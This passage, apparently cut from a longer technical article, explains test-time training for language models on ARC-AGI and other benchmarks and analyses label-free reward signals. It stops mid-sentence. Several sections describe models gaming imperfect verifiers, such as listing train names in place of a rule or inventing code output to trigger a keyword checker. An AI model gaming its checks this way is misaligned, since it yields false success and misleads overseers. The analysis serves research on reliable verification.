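# Test-time training on unlabelled problems: adapting a model by search and verification, without known answers

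## What it means to train a model on the problem it must solve

Test-time training changes a machine-learning model's weights, the numbers set by training, again after deployment. The system adjusts them on the inputs of the problem it has to solve before giving its final answer. It is not given the correct answer, so it has to learn from the problem itself. Most recent work applies the idea to large language models working on puzzles, mathematics and programming.

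One example is ARC-AGI, a benchmark of grid puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Every task follows a different rule. As *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes, a task contains two or more demonstration pairs (the median is three), each an input grid with its correct output grid, and one or more test inputs without outputs. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell takes one of ten values, usually drawn as colours. The solver has two attempts to produce the exact output grid for each test input.

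Suppose a problem has three demonstration pairs. Each input shows a few hollow rectangles, and each output shows the same rectangles with the largest one filled in red. The test input shows five new rectangles. The system may use the three pairs, including their outputs, because they are part of the question. It may also use the test input and anything it can compute from this material, such as rotated or recoloured copies of the pairs, a program that it writes and runs on them, or its own earlier guesses. It keeps what it learned before deployment, including from the benchmark's public training tasks. It may not use the hidden output grid, which is the ground-truth solution to the target problem and is used only to grade the final answer.

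The ban extends to hints from the grader. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a version of the benchmark that presents puzzles in a stream, reports whether each attempt was right but withholds the correct grid, because returning it would turn the exercise into supervised learning. The setting here does not allow even right-or-wrong feedback during adaptation. The organisers of ARC-AGI-2, the harder 2025 edition, enforce the rule by isolating the solvers. They run each one without internet access on four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors, for at most 12 hours, on 240 hidden tasks, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). That leaves about three minutes per task for any training and for answering. People take about five minutes on such a task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the benchmark's next edition.

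### Definition and near neighbours

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, write the general operation as

$$\phi^{+} = \text{Update}(\phi;\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{te}}, \mathcal{F}_{\text{te}}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{te}}$ is the set of test inputs without their answers, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{te}}$ is any feedback from tools, users or an environment (possibly none), and $\phi$ is whatever part of the system can change. Their $\phi$ may be a prompt or an external memory. Test-time training is the case in which $\phi$ consists of weights. What drives the update is a signal, meaning any quantity that the system can compute without the ground-truth solution, and signals differ greatly in reliability.

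Several other practices look similar. One is the usual way of giving a language model an ARC puzzle, which leaves the weights unchanged. For example, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) puts the demonstration pairs and the test input in one prompt and takes the model's immediate reply. If the model picks up the rule, it does so only in temporary internal activations, which disappear with the prompt. Niu and colleagues exclude such states from their definition because they arise as an ordinary part of producing an answer.

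Fixed-model search uses more computation but also leaves the weights unchanged. The system samples many attempts, scores them, and may build new prompts from the better ones, as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) notes that in this kind of search, experience with the problem can improve the next prompt but never the model. The distinction between fixed-model search and test-time training is clear in principle but harder to draw in experiments, because many test-time training methods use search to produce the attempts they train on.

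Test-time training uses test questions without their answers, so it differs from training on leaked answers, which is a fault. Such leaks happen before deployment, when solutions get into the training data. Chollet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids as bare integers, in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours, and noticed that the model used the benchmark's own colour code in its reasoning. They concluded that ARC data were well represented in the model's training, though they could not tell how much this raised its scores. Test-time training does not protect against an earlier leak. If the answer is already in the weights, a few training steps may bring it out, and the result may look like learning.

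The last neighbour shares the name. In some architectures for long texts, a small network inside the model serves as memory, and its "fast weights" $w$ change with every token read. The rule in *Select-TTT* (2026), in simplified notation, is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\, \nabla \ell\big(f(k; w_{\text{old}}),\, v\big).$$

Here $k$ and $v$ are a key vector and a value vector that the model computes from the current token, $f$ is the small network, $\ell$ is the error in its output and $\eta$ is the step size. The step trains the small network to return the value when it receives the key. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) likewise writes the prompt into fast weights before the model begins its reply. These designs update weights on the test input in order to remember the context. The system doesn't attempt the problem before the update or check anything, and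 the same rule would run on a novel or a puzzle.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than deep learning. Locally weighted regression, from the 1970s, fitted a new linear model for each test point, giving more weight to nearby training data. In the 1990s the statistician Vladimir Vapnik argued for what he called transduction, in which the learner should look for "the answer that you really need but not a more general one". A learner that must classify ten known points does not need a rule for every possible point, and it can use the positions of those ten as information. Transductive support vector machines, which are classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes, used the unlabelled test points as extra constraints on where the boundary could go.

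Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, brought the idea into deep learning. They wanted image classifiers to handle noise, blur and other changes absent from the training photographs. Their network had shared lower layers and two branches, one that classified the object and one that predicted whether the image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The rotation task needs no human labelling because the program rotates the images itself. For each test image, the system took ten gradient steps on the rotation task, changing the shared layers, then classified the object and discarded the changes. On video frames from seven object classes, average accuracy rose from 42.4%, for the same network held fixed, to 45.2%. Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs but stayed at 70.2% on airplanes, for which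 Sun and colleagues observed that rotation is a less meaningful task.

That unevenness has a simple explanation. Let $l_m$ be the loss on the main task, which nobody can compute without the answer, and $l_s$ the loss on the substitute task. A small step of size $\eta$ down the gradient of $l_s$ changes the main loss by approximately

$$l_m(\theta - \eta \nabla l_s) - l_m(\theta) \approx -\eta\, \nabla l_m \cdot \nabla l_s.$$

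The step helps when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and does harm when they oppose each other. Sun and colleagues proved a condition of this kind for convex models. The approximation applies equally to language models, where the substitute may be a test suite or a vote among the model's own answers.

Hardt and Sun (2023) later applied test-time training to language models in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*. They indexed the Pile, a text collection of 210 million sequences, and retrieved up to 50 of the most similar sequences for each test passage. They trained the model for one gradient step on each retrieved sequence, nearest first, had it predict the passage, and then reset its weights. For a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, this reduced bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, by about 20% overall, and using 20 neighbours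 gave most of the gain. Placing the same neighbours in the prompt helped little, although these models had not been trained to use retrieved text. For about 4% of a sample of validation queries, the index held a near-exact copy, so leakage was a concern even here.

These earlier experiments used small models and took their training material from a rotation task or an existing corpus. Current systems mostly generate it from the target problem. The field has grown quickly, and the literature search for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on updating weights during deployment.

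### One problem or a whole benchmark

Hardt and Sun reset the weights after each input, so each adaptation serves only that input. Yuksekgonul and colleagues take this specialization furthest. They train a language model on a single scientific or engineering problem for 50 steps, with 512 rollouts (complete attempts) at each step, at a cost of around $500. They keep the best solution found and are not concerned with whether the trained model is good for anything else.

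Other methods adapt one set of weights to all the questions in a benchmark. In an early example, *Test-Time Self-Adaptive Small Language Models for Question Answering*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on unlabelled test questions, using each model's most frequent answer to a question as the label. This raised a 3-billion-parameter model's exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries, from 54.5% to 64.0%. Fine-tuning on the labelled training set gave 74.4%.

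In this second setting, as defined in *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the method sees the test prompts, its own responses and statistics derived from them, but no reference answers or outside feedback. After adaptation, a hidden grader marks fresh responses to the same prompts, and a separate set of questions measures how far the improvement carries over. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define test-time training more narrowly, as training on an individual test instance, and treat training on an entire test set as a related but separate formulation.

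A score from benchmark-level adaptation is not comparable with an ordinary test score, partly because the two estimate different things. An ordinary test score estimates performance on similar questions that a model might be given later, and it can do so because the model has had no contact with the test questions. *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (2026) distinguishes inductive learning, which aims for low expected loss on future observations, from transductive learning, which aims for low average loss on the test inputs already available. The transductive score is the right one for a user who cares only about those test questions, but measuring performance on new questions requires a held-out set.

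The score also depends on how much test material the model has to learn from. When Sun and colleagues let changes to the model accumulate over a stream of 50,000 corrupted images, accuracy was still rising at the end, so a longer test would have given the same method a higher score.

Adaptation can also close gaps that have little to do with ability. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with versions that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then trained every model on one labelled example and the benchmark's unlabelled questions. The average lead almost vanished, though a model distilled from a stronger teacher kept an advantage. They attribute most of the original gap to familiarity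 with the task. If we compared an adapted model with unadapted ones, we would therefore credit the method with a gain that the other models could have had too.

Memorising particular questions does not seem to be the cause, at least in this case. Wang and Heckel adapted models on one half of MATH500, a set of competition problems, and tested them on the other half, where accuracy was only slightly lower. A comparison between models is fair if they have all had the same adaptation, or if they are tested on questions that none of them has seen.

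### Tools that the methods share

Updating every weight of a large model separately for each problem would take a lot of compute and memory, so most methods train an adapter instead, usually by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and the system learns two thin matrices whose product it adds: $W' = W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank (the shorter dimension of each thin matrix) of 32, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues use, $B$ and $A$ together hold 262,144. Deleting the adapter restores the original model, so the procedure can start afresh on every problem. The drawback is that LoRA can make only low-rank changes to $W$.

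Supervised fine-tuning needs pairs of an input $x$ and a desired output $y$. It raises the probability of each token in that output by minimising $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. It suits cases where the system has an output worth copying, such as the grids in demonstration pairs.

Reinforcement learning needs only a reward for each attempt. Policy-gradient methods sample rollouts from the model, called the policy in this context, then make the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. "Better" requires a baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the average reward of several rollouts on the same question, where earlier methods trained a second network to predict the reward. For $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

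$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The model is updated to maximise the following objective, given in full in *SVoT* (2026):

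$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{m_1+\dots+m_G}{G}-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right],$$

where rollout $i$ contributes the average over its tokens

$$m_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big).$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in a single update. The term with $\beta$ penalises drift from a reference model, usually the starting model. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists later variants, including Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation.

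Two properties of the formula matter for problems without known answers. First, when all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so a problem on which every attempt fails a pass-or-fail check provides no training signal. Second, the formula treats rewards the same way whatever their source, so it reinforces a wrongly rewarded attempt as strongly as a correctly rewarded one.

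Two standard measures in evaluations are pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per independent sample, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a 5% chance per sample gives a pass@50 of about 92%. Pass@k measures coverage, which is how often the model's samples include a correct solution. Getting a correct final answer also requires a way to recognise which sample is correct.

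Majority voting needs no checker, because the system samples many answers and submits the most frequent one. If 5% of samples are correct and 20% agree on the same wrong answer, more sampling makes the system more likely to submit that wrong answer. *TTRL* (2025) turns such votes into training rewards. It tracks the majority ratio, which is the share of samples that give the most common answer, and label accuracy, which measures whether that answer is correct. A system can compute the majority ratio while it adapts, but computing label accuracy requires knowing the correct answer.

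## Which signals can stand in for the missing answer

Possible signals include the majority ratio in TTRL and the number of unit tests a program passes. A system can train on any signal, but the training helps only if the signal meets three conditions. It must separate correct attempts from incorrect ones among the samples the model produces. It must vary within a batch of attempts, because otherwise there is no gradient. And it must keep tracking correctness after the model has been optimised to increase it.

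### Separating correct attempts from incorrect ones

Suppose 5% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, and a checker accepts all of those along with 10% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 50 correct and 95 incorrect ones. Incorrect attempts are so much more common that only about 34% of the accepted attempts are correct, even though the checker classifies more than 90% of all attempts correctly.

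Drawing more attempts does not raise that share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success for a system that samples $N$ attempts and submits a random one from those the checker accepts:

$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that an attempt is correct, $\tau$ and $f$ are the checker's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect attempts, and $s$ is the overall acceptance rate. With the numbers above, success rises from 5% with one attempt to 27% with ten, then levels off at 34%. Coverage is 40% at ten attempts and keeps rising towards 100%. Real selection methods show the same gap. Iyengar found that majority voting over samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stalled near 43% on MATH problems, while coverage reached 98%. Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes, but a third of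 the wrong answers on MATH500 were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

The ceiling also depends on the model. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They used the benchmark's original unit tests as the checker and a much larger hidden test suite to decide which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the unit tests, a higher share were wrong when the model was weaker. For some weaker models, this share was so high that even unlimited resampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When wrong programs were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the compute used for sampling. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program accepted on a hard problem is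 more likely to be wrong. This is a drawback for test-time training, which people mostly want for problems that the model rarely solves.

### Variation within a batch

If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, a batch of 512 rollouts has a $1-0.999^{512} \approx 40\%$ chance of containing any success. The other 60% of batches contain only failures and contribute nothing to learning. More generally, a group of $G$ rollouts with success rate $p$ has identical rewards with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$ (*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, 2026). Smaller groups have the same problem at much higher success rates. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that at 10% success and 16 rollouts, nearly one group in five contains only failures.

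The size of the gradient also depends on how much rewards vary within a group of attempts. For pass-or-fail rewards with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the gradient's size is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is largest when half the attempts succeed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on 190 MATH problems, each of which a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 rollouts. Training on these problems produced almost no advantage signal, and the drift penalty dominated the updates.

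A good average can hide this. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 27% of attempts on Iyengar's MATH problems, but almost never solves 44 of the 128.

A signal can also vary for reasons other than correctness. If a checker accepts 10% of incorrect attempts and the model succeeds 0.1% of the time, a batch of 512 contains on average about 51 accepted attempts that are incorrect and 0.5 that are correct. The gradient is large, but only about 1% of the attempts it reinforces are correct. Numerical scores can rank failed attempts and so provide a gradient before the first success, but the ranking helps only if the better-scoring failures are closer to a solution.

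### Holding up under optimisation

A signal may distinguish good attempts from bad ones at first but stop doing so once the model has trained on it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked for a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule reproduced the labels, so it also accepted a plain list of the eastbound trains.

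They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model against this checker for about 500 steps and also tracked its score on a stricter checker. The stricter checker renamed every train and car before applying the rule, so that a real rule would still work but a list of names would not. The two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the training score kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. No gap appeared in a second run that used the stricter checker as the reward.

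ARC has the same weakness. A program that stores the demonstration outputs and returns the matching one passes every demonstration pair but has nothing to return for the test input. Still, the repair of renaming the objects is encouraging because it doesn't require the hidden answer. A designer who knows what kind of shortcut to expect can sometimes block it using only the material in the task.

### Selecting with a signal and training on it

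When a system uses a signal only to choose among finished attempts, a false acceptance makes one answer wrong but leaves the model unchanged. If the model is then trained on the accepted attempts, training reinforces the error, and the next batch may contain more of it.

In the example where 5% of attempts are correct and 14.5% are accepted, the GRPO formula gives every accepted attempt, right or wrong, an advantage of about +2.43 and every rejected one about −0.41. The result depends on whether the model can learn to reproduce the accepted errors.

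If the checker errs at random, the model can't. Any incorrect attempt then has a one-in-ten chance of +2.43 and a nine-in-ten chance of −0.41, which averages −0.13, so incorrect attempts become rarer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the process with an equation for $b$, the probability of an incorrect attempt:

$$\dot b = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2, \qquad J = \tau - f.$$

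Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(b)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Incorrect attempts eventually disappear if $J$ is positive and replace the correct ones if it is negative. If every attempt is incorrect at the start ($b = 1$), nothing changes, however good the checker is. In the example $J$ is 0.9, so the checker that limits selection to 34% could, in theory, train the model to nearly perfect accuracy, provided the checker's errors are random.

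Rad and colleagues artificially flipped rewards on Python tasks and found that learning reversed at $J=0$, as predicted. Noise still lowers accuracy in runs of finite length. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites results from the same experiments at $J=0.3$. Accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards.

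Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose all the accepted failures in the example share one flaw, which the checker always accepts. Attempts with the flaw then receive +2.43 every time, just like correct ones, and they start out almost twice as common. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several answers earn the same reward, the one with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the others. If the flawed attempts and the correct attempts each behave like a single answer, the flawed ones will eventually displace the correct ones.

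Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors by corrupting an exact checker for decimal arithmetic. One version accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and another any response containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with the clean checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". Accuracy was much lower with "python" because the model included the word by writing code and then made up the output, whereas it could open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly.

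A third version accepted answers that were close to the right one. Within about 50 steps the checker was accepting almost every incorrect answer, so the rewards stopped varying and learning stalled. Halving the tolerance band, so that it covered errors on one side only, made the checker strictly more accurate at the start but led to a worse outcome. Error rates measured before training are therefore a poor guide to how training will turn out.

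False rejections did less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

A system's reward can rise while its accuracy falls, and its training record may not reveal this. Suppose the checker's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of wrong answers among accepted ones rises from 20% to 40%. Reward goes up, but the probability of a correct answer falls from 40% to 36%. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that if the checker is the only source of feedback, the complete record of prompts, responses, rewards and gradients looks the same whether all accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. They propose auditing some accepted responses to check whether they are actually correct.

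Audits with an exact checker work if they are frequent enough. Egashira and colleagues found that using the checker on every tenth step mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In test-time training, such audits aren't possible on the target problem, so the evidence for a signal has to come from how it works, from a second check that misses different errors, or from other problems with known answers.

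### Where the information comes from

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides label-free rewards into intrinsic ones, which come from the model's own outputs and probabilities, and external ones, which come from outside data or procedures.

| Signal | Source of the information | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Correct outputs for other inputs, given in the task | Which of the rules that fit the pairs also holds for the test input |
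| Execution | What a program does when it runs | Whether that is what the task asks for |
| Exact checker | A formal criterion, such as a valid proof | Whether the formal criterion matches the question |
| Scorer | A measured or certified quality, such as running time | How much better a solution could be |
| Agreement | Other samples from the same model | Whether the shared answer is correct |
| Confidence | The model's own token probabilities | Whether the model is right to be confident |
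| Generated problems | New problems with checkable answers | Whether practice on them helps with the target |

The results of running a program are often used only to produce another signal. SOAR, a program-search system, uses hindsight relabelling, which runs a failed program to find the different task that it does solve. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that generates test inputs without known outputs, runs many candidate programs on them and scores each program by how much its outputs agree with the others'. The method makes low-scoring programs less probable but, as a precaution, does not directly reinforce high-scoring ones.

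A model can also write complete unit tests, including the expected outputs. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training a 14-billion-parameter model with tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model worked about as well as training it with ground-truth supervision. But Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of software-repair tasks in which 61.9% of the tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution.

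Confidence is the signal that needs the least extra computation, since the model already computes token probabilities. He et al. compared several versions. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities made the model's responses too brief, because every extra token lowers the product. Rewarding low average entropy, or low uncertainty about each next token, led the model to pad its answers with repetition.

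They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, with confidence as the only reward. The model's most probable answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its existing answer. This reward can't distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer. Agreement has a similar weakness when the most common answer is wrong.

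He and colleagues expect external signals to scale better, arguing that a compiler does not become a weaker checker as the model improves. The compiler stays the same, but the errors it lets through depend on what the model submits. The checker in the train experiment was also fixed and deterministic, and it became less informative once the model had found the shortcut. Using a checker that is independent of the model removes one source of error, but the checker may still not test everything a correct answer requires.

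### What "unlabelled" covers

The demonstration pairs in an ARC task are labelled examples, so only the test inputs are unlabelled. Training on the pairs is allowed, but it is supervised learning from a very small dataset.

Public unit tests are a similar case. Some programming problems come with tests that give the correct outputs for a few inputs. The private tests are reserved for grading, so a method that trained on them would be using the answer key. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), which varies the strength of the checker, treats the public tests of the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark as a weak checker and defines correctness by the public and private tests together.

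The effect of missing tests varies. Expanding HumanEval's test suite 80-fold lowered measured pass@k by as much as 28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi. In a training study on MBPP, another set of Python exercises, incomplete tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged. The model apparently did not learn to exploit the incomplete tests.

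A proof assistant such as Lean has a kernel, a small program that checks every step and accepts only valid proofs. This makes it seem the safest signal, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) stresses that the kernel certifies the formal statement, not the original question. A translation of the question into Lean may use natural numbers where the question is about integers. Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers so that 3 − 5 is 0, so the claim that $a-b$ is never negative has a valid proof there, although it is false for integers.

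Contradictory assumptions are worse, since anything can be proved from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formalised statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals that passed a check in which a model translated it back into ordinary language. Reviewers of the proof later found that the statement's assumptions contradicted each other. The project now replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the proof still holds. If a system writes its own formal statement, the checker is exact for that statement, but the translation of the problem into formal language is a guess about the missing answer.

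The last case is a critic, a model trained to judge attempts using labelled solutions to other problems. It needs no answer to the target problem, but it does depend on those other labels. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, analyse one such method, which trains a verifier on $n$ attempts labelled for correctness and then optimises the model against it. They compare this with "verifier-free" training, in which the model imitates $n$ correct expert solutions.

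The reward is 0 for each token until the response reaches a correct solution and 1 for each token after that, up to a budget of $H$ tokens. With a budget of 1,000, a response that first reaches a correct solution at token 400 earns about 600. In the worst case, imitation falls short of the best achievable expert by an amount of order $H/\sqrt{n}$, whereas the verifier-based method falls short by at most order $H/n$. If $n$ grows in proportion to $H$, imitation's shortfall grows like $\sqrt{H}$, while the verifier-based method's stays bounded. Imitation does badly because it copies efficient and wasteful solutions alike, whereas the reward is higher for efficient ones.

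The theorem requires that the starting model's solutions vary widely in length and that the model have a reasonable chance of producing attempts clearly better than its own average. The second requirement is a form of coverage, so the theorem doesn't help with problems the model never solves. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) makes the related point that how far sampling with an imperfect verifier falls short of the optimum depends jointly on the model's coverage and the verifier's trade-off between true and false acceptances.

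Setlur and colleagues found the predicted gap in a synthetic task and in mathematics with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. But both methods they compared use supervision, either correct solutions or correctness labels. The theorem supports learning from reliable judgments of correctness over copying solutions, but it does not show that a model can do without labels. When a test-time training method relies on a critic, a fair comparison gives search with a fixed model the same critic, since otherwise part of the gain may come from the critic's labels.

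## Training on the worked examples inside a task

An ARC task has only about three demonstration pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning on so few would mostly teach a model to reproduce their outputs. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) instead turned the pairs into a few hundred small training tasks. Each has the same form as the real question, with some worked examples, a new input and an output to predict.

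### The method, step by step

Take the rectangle puzzle again, where the rule is to fill the largest rectangle in red, and call its demonstration pairs A, B and C. The system puts A and B in the prompt as worked examples, adds the input of C, and trains the model to produce C's output. It then does the same with B held out, and again with A held out. In symbols, the task that holds out pair $j$ is

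$$d_j = \big(\{(x_k, y_k)\}_{k \neq j},\; x_j,\; y_j\big).$$

This gives three tasks, or six if the system also swaps the order of the two worked examples.

Reversible transformations multiply these training tasks. If the system rotates or mirrors every grid in a task, the result is another valid task, because the largest rectangle is still the largest. A square has eight such symmetries, counting the one that changes nothing, so six tasks become 48. Swapping colours adds more tasks. When red becomes blue throughout, the model has to fill the rectangle in blue, so it must read the fill colour from the examples rather than memorise "red". With five colour schemes, the 48 tasks become 240, just under the limit of 250 that Akyürek and colleagues set.

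The system trains a separate LoRA adapter for each puzzle by supervised fine-tuning on these tasks. When A and B are the worked examples and C is held out, the loss covers C's output as well as B's, which the model predicts after seeing only A. The loss excludes A's output because the model can't infer the rule before seeing an example.

The model then answers the real question, with all three pairs in the prompt. It answers many times, on rotated and mirrored versions of the puzzle, and the system reverses the transformation on each answer so that the grids can be compared. The system varies the puzzle instead of using random sampling, the more usual way to get varied answers, because the model writes the grid out directly, and randomness strong enough to produce different grids also makes each grid less coherent.

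Two rounds of voting choose the final answers. The first keeps the three most frequent grids under each transformation, and the second picks the two most frequent grids among those, which become the two attempts that ARC allows. Suppose the adapted model usually fills the correct rectangle but tends to fill the lowest one when the puzzle is upside down. That mistake may win the first round for the upside-down version, but it loses the second because it does not recur under the other transformations.

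The procedure therefore uses the correct outputs from the demonstrations to update the weights, and uses agreement among the answers produced under different transformations to choose what to submit.

### Results on ARC

Akyürek and colleagues tested which steps mattered using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 80 tasks from ARC's public validation set. They had already fine-tuned the model on synthetic puzzles in the same format. Test-time training raised the number of tasks it solved about sixfold. They report the rise as 5% to 29%, but the losses they give for reduced versions of the method fit only if 29 is the number of tasks solved, which would be 36% of the 80.

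Without the transformations, the model solved 16 fewer of those tasks. Training on single input-output pairs, without worked examples in the prompt, reduced the number solved by 11. Sharing a single adapter across all the puzzles reduced it by seven, probably because ARC tasks are all similar as model inputs and their gradients conflict. Including the loss on the worked examples made only a small difference. Model size mattered less than expected, as models with 1 and 3 billion parameters reached the same accuracy after adaptation.

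On all 400 validation tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.3% with fine-tuning alone and 47.1% with test-time training and voting added, so the gain reflects both additions. A closer comparison uses BARC, another group's model, which scored 39.3% with that group's simpler form of test-time training and 53.0% with this one. The base model is the same, but the new pipeline still differs in several ways, including separate adapters, more transformations and the two-round vote.

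Akyürek and colleagues then combined the adapted model with BARC's program synthesiser, which writes programs that reproduce the demonstration pairs and runs them on the test input. They report a combined score of 61.9% in their text and 62.8% in their table. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also lists 62.8%. The average person scores 60.2% and the best person 97.8%. The two approaches had become more alike. Before this form of adaptation, BARC's grid-predicting model solved 42.2% of the tasks that the synthesiser solved, and afterwards it solved 73.5%.

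The same combination reached only 47.5% on ARC Prize's unpublished semi-private tasks. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that those tasks differ more from the training data. They also acknowledge that they used 80 of the public tasks to choose settings such as the learning rate, and that Llama may have been trained on the public tasks. The semi-private score is therefore the better measure of how well the method solves new puzzles.

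These were strong results for a small open model in late 2024, but they were near the top only briefly. When the paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, its comparison table listed OpenAI's o3 at 82.8% on the public set.

### Results on language tasks

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 27 language tasks, such as closing a sequence of brackets or putting adjectives in the right order. Akyürek and colleagues gave the model ten labelled examples of each task and tested it on the remaining questions, about 240 for most tasks. Text can't be rotated or mirrored, so they trained only on the held-out pairs and 40 shuffles of their order. This time they did no fine-tuning beforehand and used no voting.

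An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50.5% with the ten examples in its prompt and 57.8% after test-time training on the same examples, averaged over five random choices of examples. This is cleaner evidence that updating the weights helps than the ARC scores are, because both versions are given the same labels and answer in the same way. However, the adapted version uses more computation, and the experiment did not give the fixed model an equal amount for search.

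The form of the training tasks mattered here too. Training on isolated pairs reached 51.5% accuracy, barely better than no training. Without the shuffling, accuracy was 55.7%. Unlike on ARC, a single adapter shared by all the tasks did better than separate ones. The instructions make it obvious which task is which, and training on some tasks improves performance on others. For example, practice on logical deductions about five objects improves deductions about three.

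Accuracy rose by at least two points on 12 of the 27 tasks and fell by at least two points on two. One of those two was evaluating Boolean expressions, where it fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues think adaptation helps most with structured patterns that are unfamiliar to the model, and less with tasks that need explicit step-by-step calculation. They trained the model to answer without intermediate reasoning, which may not suit such calculations, but they leave the cause open.

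### Adapting a vector instead of the weights

Even a small adapter holds many numbers, and three pairs say little about what they should be. Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, adjust only a vector $z$ that stands for the rule. Their Latent Program Network has an encoder, which turns each demonstration pair into a guess at $z$, and a decoder, which takes an input grid and $z$ and produces an output grid. For a new puzzle, the system averages the guesses and then improves the average by gradient ascent:

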